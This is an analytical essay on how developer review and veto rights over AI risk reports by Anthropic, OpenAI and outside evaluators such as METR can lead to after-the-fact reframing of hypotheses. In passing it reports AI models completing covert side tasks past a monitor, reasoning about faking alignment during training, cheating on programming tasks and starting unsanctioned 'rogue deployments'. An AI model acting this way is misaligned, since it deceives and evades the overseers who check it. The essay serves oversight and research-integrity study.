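Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage is harder to classify because its threat models changed during drafting and review. METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of the report.

If reviewers prompted those revisions after the evidence cutoff, part of the first condition holds, but Anthropic did tell readers about the revisions in general terms. A reviewer might think of a danger that Anthropic had overlooked, which would give Anthropic more to rule out. Or Anthropic might narrow a scenario because the evidence could not exclude the original one, which would make its conclusion easier to support. A reader who knows only that the threat models changed can't tell these cases apart.

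Anthropic published METR's review together with the report, and the review shows that the two did not fully agree. For example, Anthropic claimed in the report that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) found this claim imprecise about which tasks it covered and did not think it applied to simple reasoning.

Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so little depended on the outcome and the company had less reason than usual to want a particular conclusion. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model's release depended on the reviewer's verdict.

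### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

The best-documented revision is to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026. The report argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". METR began its official review the next day, using an unredacted copy. It asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic gave METR a revised report on 3 March.

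METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February text, and a second review with the same title covers the March text. METR published both, although Anthropic had the right to veto them. Each lists the objections that METR dropped after the revision, so readers can trace most of METR's requests. Journals that practise open peer review provide similar records, but few studies of HARKing had them.

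Anthropic's argument rested on four claims:

1. Its training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals.
2. Its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans made ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards were in place.

METR dropped two "significant" objections and six minor ones in its second review. It defines a significant objection as one that casts real doubt on a claim without affecting the main conclusion. METR's rating of the first claim rose from "mostly agree" to "agree", but it remained "uncertain" about the third. It agreed with the overall conclusion both times, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

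#### Changes to the reasoning

One of METR's significant objections was that Anthropic's argument about how a model might acquire dangerous goals dealt mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from other stages of training. Anthropic did not change the claim it was arguing for, but METR no longer listed this objection among its doubts in its second review, so Anthropic had presumably addressed the other stages or limited what it claimed about them.

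Most of the minor objections were also about reasoning. In two places METR thought Anthropic had asserted something without explaining why it was true. In another, it wanted Anthropic to separate two claims: that people would notice harmful information spreading between copies of the model, and that the spread would do little damage if they didn't. New explanations of this kind may well be post hoc, but they don't change what Anthropic predicted.

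Anthropic also added information about the result of a test of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would catch it before release. It had left out the score because it had not managed to get Opus 4.6 to try properly and so had little confidence in the outcome. METR thought readers should have the score, and Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low. The addition makes the report more complete, provided that readers don't mistake a low score on a failed test for evidence of safety.

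METR also asked for a change that would lead to new evidence. Anthropic had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each of its training environments from 0 to 100 for how far it might reward a model for seeking power. No environment scored above 18, but the rating had failed to run on a small minority of them, according to the published report. METR learned that this minority was 4%, and that people at Anthropic had checked those environments and not found them more worrying than the rest. METR suggested rewording the instructions for the rating. If Anthropic reran the ratings with the new wording, its hypothesis would come before the new scores, as it does when a journal reviewer's idea leads to a new experiment.

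#### The request for falsifiable claims

METR's other significant objection comes closest to passive HARKing. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools or deleted files by accident. It treated these mistakes as indirect evidence that the model was not reliable enough to hide bad intentions across many tests. METR wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities sabotage would require, ideally through "falsifiable claims that can be tested". By then Anthropic had finished its tests and released the model, so any such claim would come after the results.

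The effect on readers would depend on the kind of claim. In one test, Opus 4.6 tried to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one, and it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no human comparison and no clear threshold for concern. Suppose it had responded to METR by writing that a dangerous model would succeed at least half the time. Opus 4.6 would pass easily, but only because Anthropic set that threshold after seeing the score. Unless Anthropic disclosed that the hypothesis was post hoc, readers would assume it had been made before the test.

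Anthropic could instead have predicted that Opus 4.6 would fail at a long, difficult task that nobody had yet given it. That prediction would be a priori for the new task, even though it came after the earlier tests. METR seems to have had something like this in mind, since it wanted the claims even if testing them "might be difficult".

METR dropped the objection after reading the March text, but in its second review it still complained of a relative lack of falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could perform. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic described the necessary abilities more clearly but made few firm predictions about them. METR had asked for the description first and for falsifiable claims only "ideally", so it could reasonably be satisfied with one and not the other. If so, the revision contained few new predictions that readers could mistake for original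 ones.

Both reviews also make a smaller objection that raises the same problem. Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. METR was right to want a limit, but by March everyone involved had seen examples of misbehaviour. In two of 250 observations, for instance, Opus 4.6 had explicitly reasoned about pretending to go along with its training. On one set of long programming tasks, METR found the model cheating in more than 10% of runs. Any limit that Anthropic set for Opus 4.6 at that stage would have been shaped by these results, though the same limit would be a proper a priori threshold for the next model.

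Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments behind the 18% figure had methodological problems and that the model's real success rate was probably lower, which the February report did not mention. This information made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

At least one of METR's requests would have made an assumption more visible. METR asked Anthropic to list, among the assumptions its conclusion depended on, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. The March text still did not list this assumption. METR's wording suggests that the 2025 pilot report had included it. If so, METR was asking Anthropic to restore it, much as a journal reviewer might ask authors to restore a missing hypothesis.

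#### Did readers hear about the revision?

When METR (2026) published the reviews, it expected Anthropic to update the public report so that its content resembled the March text. METR advised readers to use the first review, which assessed the report as METR originally received it.

Anthropic's public log of updates to its safety policy and related documents (Anthropic, 2026) records the publication of the sabotage report on 10 February but no revised version up to 26 May. The log is mainly about the policy itself, so Anthropic could have replaced the report without adding an entry. Anthropic does record much smaller changes elsewhere. For example, the changelog of the Opus 4.6 system card lists the correction of a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

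METR's reviews, the main public account of what changed, contain no example of Anthropic replacing or removing a failed prediction, so the known changes do not meet the second condition for passive HARKing. The clearer description of the abilities needed for sabotage could still mislead someone who reads only a revised report if Anthropic doesn't say it wrote the description after testing the model.

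### The staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the danger from AI that automates research as "very low". Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the company's automated tests for them to be much use, so the rating depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

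Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied more risk; three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, and the risk report then stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

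In its reviews of the sabotage report, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. METR began reviewing the section on automated research on 6 March, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show that the person's answer was no.

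METR proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. The proposed change corrects a factual claim, so it isn't HARKing even though it came after the results.

A second, smaller correction concerned how the risk report worded a survey question. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but the report left out "modest", so readers would think employees had rejected a broader possibility than the one they had considered. Restoring the word would make the reported question match the original, which is the opposite of passive HARKing.

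#### Did Anthropic correct it?

On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated one assumed that Anthropic would make both corrections. The updated review therefore contains no criticism of how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR (2026) again advised readers to use the original and promised a further review if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinions.

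The public log contains no correction up to 26 May, although, as with the sabotage report, one may have been made without being logged. In its updated review, METR was describing a change it expected, but a reader who saw only that review could easily assume the correction had already happened.

#### What the correction would leave unsolved

Even with the right count, the follow-up was lopsided. Suppose that four of 16 people believe a model meets a threshold and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count is six yes and ten no. If the company goes back only to the six, it corrects three mistaken answers and ends with three yeses. This is closer to the true figure of four, but it misses the believer who answered no by mistake. Any misreadings that remain make the model look safer than the respondents think it is.

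METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But it thought employees might feel freer to give a worrying answer in a survey than in a direct conversation with the people running the survey.

The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result. METR considered this a significant problem because calling a risk very low requires evidence that the chance is much lower than 50%.

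Anthropic also told employees in the survey what it expected. The introduction said the company would use the answers to decide whether the model needed a higher level of safeguards, and the label above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Writing down an expectation in advance normally protects against HARKing, but here employees could read it before they answered, and METR thought it might have nudged them towards lower estimates.

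It also isn't obvious which claim the survey was meant to support. In its summary, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research in important fields. In the detailed section, as METR quotes it, Anthropic claimed only that the model was neither at that point nor "very close to" it. Answers of "below 50% within three months" fit the weaker claim better.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for reasons not in the risk report. It relied partly on its own evaluations and partly on the absence of credible reports, during months of public use, that anyone had used Opus 4.6 to automate a major field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A revised report that adopted METR's reasons would be more convincing, but it could mislead readers into thinking Anthropic had relied on those reasons in February. Because METR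 gave the reasons in its own review, readers can see that they were METR's and when they became available.

METR also thought Anthropic's threat model was too narrow, because AI that handled all the engineering and experiments could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the research direction. The updated review kept this objection, so METR evidently didn't expect Anthropic to rewrite the threat model for a report it had already published.

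Anthropic clarified a related threshold in its safety policy on 2 April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity. The policy referred to AI that doubled the rate of progress, which could have meant doubling either the growth in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified the first meaning, which is probably the harder threshold for a model to cross, since researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast. The change came after the February assessment and at other people's prompting, but readers can check it because Anthropic announced it, explained the reason and published a marked-up copy of the policy.

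### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. As The Next Web reported, it gave a less reassuring verdict than the company had given in February. Both reports are dated, so readers can see that the later verdict was a change and not Anthropic's view all along.

Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing Anthropic's safety policy, had been able to request an external review of such reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the trust had not done so for this one. He also thought that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. If he is right, the fault is different from passive HARKing, because Anthropic included the criticism in the text without changing its claims.

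## What changed when developers or governments reviewed external evaluators' reports?

Developers have asked external evaluators to remove material from their reports, but there is no public case of a developer persuading an evaluator to change a hypothesis or a conclusion. The known edits are small. OpenAI had METR delete a reference to an unpublished draft, and METR reworded one minor criticism after Anthropic checked its text. By late 2026 Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's reports but was redacting far more of the evidence in them. There is no public record of a government asking for such changes.

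Nearly all of this information comes from the evaluators, mostly from METR. An evaluator that had conceded something important would have little reason to disclose it, and a nondisclosure agreement might forbid it. The short list of known edits is therefore only weak evidence about undisclosed ones.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's 2025 reports

OpenAI read METR's evaluation of GPT-5 and its later review of gpt-oss-120b before their release. For the gpt-oss review, METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. METR says it changed no conclusion or takeaway in either report because of OpenAI's review.

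OpenAI had more influence over the questions. Its guidelines for the gpt-oss review limited METR to recommending extra tests, or better ways of drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI asked it only whether the reasons for the danger thresholds were clear, not whether they were valid. In the survey of British academics, too, a report's verdict was more closely related to who had set the questions than to later requests for changes. METR listed these limits on its review, so readers at least know that it never endorsed the thresholds.

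### The removed reference to a draft

METR made one material edit to the gpt-oss review. The review had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper on the experiments and an earlier draft when describing OpenAI's response to METR's request for clear danger criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR removed it and explained the removal in a footnote.

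The edit was not HARKing, because METR still reported its finding that OpenAI had not published clear criteria. The edit also doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its criteria, since the two versions may have differed only in how clearly OpenAI explained itself.

The edit matters because OpenAI wrote the draft before it ran the final experiments on gpt-oss-120b. Any criteria in the draft for judging the results therefore predated the final results. Comparing the draft with the published paper, much as one might compare a dissertation with the article that came out of it, might have shown whether OpenAI changed its criteria after seeing those results. The draft might also have helped readers judge OpenAI's later statement that it had preregistered its thresholds.

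Developers have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private, but doing so conceals changed hypotheses as well as typing errors. Drafts contain mistakes, and a company that expected reviewers to quote from them would probably share fewer, or share them too late for the advice to be useful. OpenAI may well apply its confidentiality rule to every draft, regardless of content.

### What OpenAI could have blocked

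METR described OpenAI's powers more fully in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR reports no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone". This fits OpenAI's statement that outside teams apply their own methods in external testing. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

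That right covered a large part of the report. METR mainly measured the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max. METR could publish anything that depended only on access the public now had, which probably included this estimate. But METR also concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to contribute to an AI takeover in the next six months if current trends held, and it based this partly on written assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify. For example, OpenAI said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. OpenAI could probably have blocked this conclusion while letting METR publish the measurement.

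When METR projected future abilities, it moved the model's date back by 60 days because OpenAI might have been using similar models internally before releasing this one. METR notes that it chose 60 days before OpenAI had shared anything on the subject. The projection gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR settled on 20 hours as a cautious upper bound, which it considered justified in light of confidential information it received later. Readers can't tell whether METR also had the 20 hours in mind before it saw OpenAI's information.

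On 12 November, during testing, OpenAI also told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR did so and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The request led to new tests, so it was not a reframing request. A bug is also more likely to lower a model's score than to raise it, so the rerun probably worked against OpenAI's interest in a low score.

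METR no longer covered the danger that a model might sabotage OpenAI's own work, which it had covered for GPT-5. It told readers this and explained that a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer. If METR had planned to test for sabotage and then dropped the test at OpenAI's request without telling readers, that would have come close to passive HARKing.

### Anthropic's veto in spring 2026

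In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR says both documents went through several revisions as the two sides exchanged information. For the two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR gave a much more detailed account of what changed.

Anthropic had a general right to veto those reviews. METR says this was because the process was still a pilot, and that in future it wants developers to review its publications only for redactions. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. That made the veto harder to use, because people would have known about the review and could have asked why it never appeared.

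After publication review, METR made only one change, rephrasing a minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had altered the scale and training of its models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the published version, METR still disputes Anthropic's argument that the two models were similar enough for Opus 4.6 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR says the changes might be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. Readers therefore see less of the evidence for this criticism, though METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

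Private information from Anthropic affected the reviews more than this rephrasing did. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic should investigate why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, but it withdrew the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause. METR marked such points as "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see what it originally objected to but not the evidence that changed its mind. This records the revision honestly, although readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

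METR also assessed the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its own report. METR thought that publishing them would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little disadvantage. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report had no redactions for METR to assess. It relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. A redaction shows readers where something is missing, which they can't see when a developer leaves evidence out from the start.

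A veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate and unaltered. For example, if evaluators wrote 100 reports, 20 of them alarming, and developers blocked half of the alarming ones, readers would see 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) were alarming, instead of the true 20%. This is publication bias. It would become passive HARKing only if an evaluator avoided the veto by changing its account of what it had tested or expected.

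Anthropic does not seem to have used its influence in this way. In May, METR (2026) published its critical review of the automated research section. METR has also evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with no company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It did not need permission to publish those reports, but it had no inside information.

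### The Frontier Risk Report

For its next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR gave developers less control over the text but let them leave without anyone knowing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all four. The public report found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

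None of the companies had a right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. Because the private reports came first, a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out.

The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that a number of interesting supporting details were redacted without mention. One week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, then made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct details or add information. METR doesn't list these edits, but its description suggests they didn't change what it said it had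 tested, expected or concluded, as a response to a reframing request would.

METR was unusually candid about omissions that nobody had requested. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

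These omissions are not passive HARKing, because no one asked METR to reframe anything. They would be active HARKing if METR had cut a hypothesis it set out to test. But METR describes the omitted claims as weak and of little relevance, and a careful editor might have cut them anyway. It is less clear whether METR applied the same standard to flattering claims. If it cut weak claims only when they were unflattering, its report would favour the companies even if every remaining sentence was well supported.

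An evaluator who anticipates a developer's reaction can decide against a sentence before writing it. This is harder to trace than a developer's request, which usually leaves an email or a margin comment. One reader replied to METR's online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The reply may underrate how much a developer gains from a credible outside opinion, but METR's own account partly supports its claim.

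### Negotiations over independence

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

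According to those people, the companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, might take its secrets to a rival. The fear is plausible, because METR later made agreements with both companies. But as another source told Reuters, outsiders may need the same information to judge a model's risk that the developer regards as valuable intellectual property. This can lead to arguments and redactions.

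According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings and decided what to publish. New evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose large cuts.

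Anthropic's distinction is partly justified, because a new evaluator is more likely to misunderstand a result. But a company that can refuse to sign off a report can object to its conclusions as well as its mistakes. An evaluator new to Anthropic would also find it hard to tell a correction from a request to reframe the report, because it has less experience with the models and is less able to check the company's explanation.

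### Anthropic's new terms and METR's November report

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It said it couldn't publish all safety-relevant information because some could help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff began working inside Anthropic, and that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

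The effect of such terms was visible within weeks in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

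Readers of that report know METR's verdict and roughly how much of its basis is redacted, but they can't check whether the verdict follows from the evidence. This is a bigger problem than usual because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would want to know which one METR expected before it looked. The redactions are not HARKing, because they did not change what METR said it had tested, but they would make it harder for outsiders to notice HARKing by either organisation.

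METR was still able to make the kind of comparison that OpenAI had removed a year earlier. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

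A doubling of the rate of progress is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the difference in wording between the private and public versions mattered. Anthropic left out of the public version that the rate might already have more than doubled. Both versions used the same threshold, so Anthropic did not replace one hypothesis with another. But readers learned how uncertain the claim was only because METR had seen the private text and could write about it.

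### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own programme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four participants are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of AI models). The public terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to compare with METR's terms for its November report on Anthropic.

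| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
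| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

The wording of Apollo's agreement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is the most useful against reframing because it rules out one bad reason for a redaction. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. However, a developer could still hide an unfavourable finding by calling it confidential, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether confidentiality was the real reason.

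OpenAI can also ask for a delay. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix what they find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is normal practice for security flaws, since publishing a flaw can help attackers. When the finding is about a model's behaviour, a delay could also create pressure to reframe the report. OpenAI might retrain the model and then ask the evaluator to present the report as a study of how well the repair worked. That would be a good study, but it would need new tests, and readers should still learn what the evaluator first found.

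When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first approaches its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that the committee will receive the complete findings without redactions. The committee can therefore compare the redacted and complete versions without relying on the staff who asked for the cuts, though it is itself part of OpenAI's structure.

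The ban on publishing results from internal-only models could leave readers with an incomplete account. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it noticed an unexpected kind of deception there, then tested a released model for the same behaviour and found none, its published result would be correct, and it would have formed the hypothesis before testing the released model. But readers would not learn what prompted the test, and might conclude that nobody had seen the behaviour in any model. Transluce could warn them that something was missing by saying that the restriction had affected its conclusions.

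Apollo is under a different restriction, which bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees' memories are often the best evidence of what a team expected before it saw its results, although OpenAI may reasonably worry that a casual remark is wrong or out of date. If an engineer told Apollo that the team had originally planned to use a stricter threshold, and no document recorded it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it.

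OpenAI published the four claims that Apollo will assess, such as the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards. Anyone can compare these claims with Apollo's final reports, which makes later reframing easier to spot.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work can still make models safer, but readers shouldn't expect an independent verdict from it.

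### Criticism and OpenAI's answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued the terms fell well short of that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal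 Slack messages.

The lack of access to messages matters for HARKing in particular, because a developer's staff may never write a formal preregistration but are quite likely to tell each other in dated messages what they expect a test to show, or which score would worry them. An evaluator who could search those messages might be able to establish whether the company set a threshold in its report before or after it had the results.

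OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learns. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators would have deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. The first pilots last only six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo, so OpenAI could still loosen the terms. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, which is a good reason to treat the first round as a trial but also gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

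### Government powers over evaluators' reports

There is no publicly documented case of the EU, the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asking an independent AI evaluator to change its hypothesis or conclusions. None of the three has a published power to rewrite an evaluator's report.

The EU has the strongest formal position. Developers can use its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, with any available external evaluators' reports. The AI Office can demand more information from the developer and, under the AI Act, evaluate a model itself. These powers could easily lead a developer to revise its own report, but they don't let the AI Office edit an external evaluator's findings.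 The Code also leaves evaluators in control of publishing their work.

The British and American institutes have mostly tested models themselves, by agreement with the developers, so they are more often the evaluator, like METR, than the client. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it gave early versions of o3 and the final release candidates to outside testers, including both institutes, and that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Both institutes can publish their own reports, but when a finding appears only in a system card, the developer chose it and wrote the text around it. Readers of the card can't tell whether the institute ran other tests or had expected a different result.

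The lack of documented cases is not very reassuring. The Dutch justice ministry's interference in research became public only because of a whistleblower and internal documents. Changes made inside a government institute would be even harder to find. If a senior official asked the institute's staff to reframe a draft, the request would stay within the government, and the published report would name only the institute.

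## Who is responsible for the framing of a revised report?

All else equal, Rubin judges passive HARKing less harshly than active HARKing, because the authors are not trying to hide anything from the editor. In passive HARKing, the editor has read the failed hypothesis and may have asked the authors to remove it. In active HARKing, the authors remove it before submission, so the editor cannot object.

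This argument covers only the people who decide on publication. In the same paper, Rubin judges constructed hypotheses by what the authors hide from readers. Authors who build a hypothesis from their results without saying so hide that those results could not have contradicted it and that it may fit one set of data too closely. Readers know just as little if a reviewer suggested the hypothesis. Rubin accepts that the circumstances of a request matter and wants people to judge each case separately. But he also tells authors who are unsure whether they may leave out a hypothesis to ask the editor and reviewers, and this helps little if the editor and reviewers want it left out.

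Rubin's comparison is even weaker for AI reports. A developer decides for itself whether to publish a risk report, so it has no editor to be candid with. An external reviewer may know what the draft said, but those who act on the published text, such as a hospital choosing a model or a regulator deciding whether to investigate one, do not. If a developer with approval rights asks an evaluator to reframe a report, the developer is both the editor and the party that wanted the change, so the evaluator's openness with the developer protects nobody else.

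After passive HARKing, a reviewer who remembers the original claim can at least tell the public about it, if their contract allows that.

### The case for holding the author responsible

The simplest rule is that whoever signs a report answers for everything in it, including wording that somebody else proposed. Medical journals take roughly this view. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically reviewed the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. *Authorship*, from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, says that every definition of authorship requires a substantial contribution and accountability for the work "and its published form", which would include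 its framing.

The best argument for holding authors responsible for the framing is that they know what they expected before the results came in, and they can refuse to put their names on the report. Nearly every paper changes in review, so if a reviewer's suggestion were an excuse, authors would nearly always have one. COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) say that the paper belongs to its authors and that reviewers should suggest changes that make it clearer, not ones that extend the work beyond its current scope.

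Naming the people responsible also gives readers somebody to ask. ICMJE asks that one author remain available after publication to answer criticism, and that groups identify the members who take responsibility. A system card may list only a company's name, so readers know which company to blame but can't tell who on the team knew the original threshold.

The rule is hard on authors who can't easily refuse. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* advises authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their analysis or freedom to publish. ICMJE (2026) later added that agreements for sponsored research should expressly give authors access to the supporting data. By this standard, an evaluator who gives a developer control over its conclusions is at fault as soon as it signs the contract. That seems too strict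 for AI evaluation, because an evaluator who rejected every such contract might never test an unreleased model, and the public would learn even less.

### The case for holding the requester responsible

Spector thinks editors must be accountable for what they ask of authors. In *Our Editors Must Practice Research Integrity*, he also says an editor who sees a reviewer suggest new hypotheses should tell the authors in the decision letter that making the change would be inappropriate.

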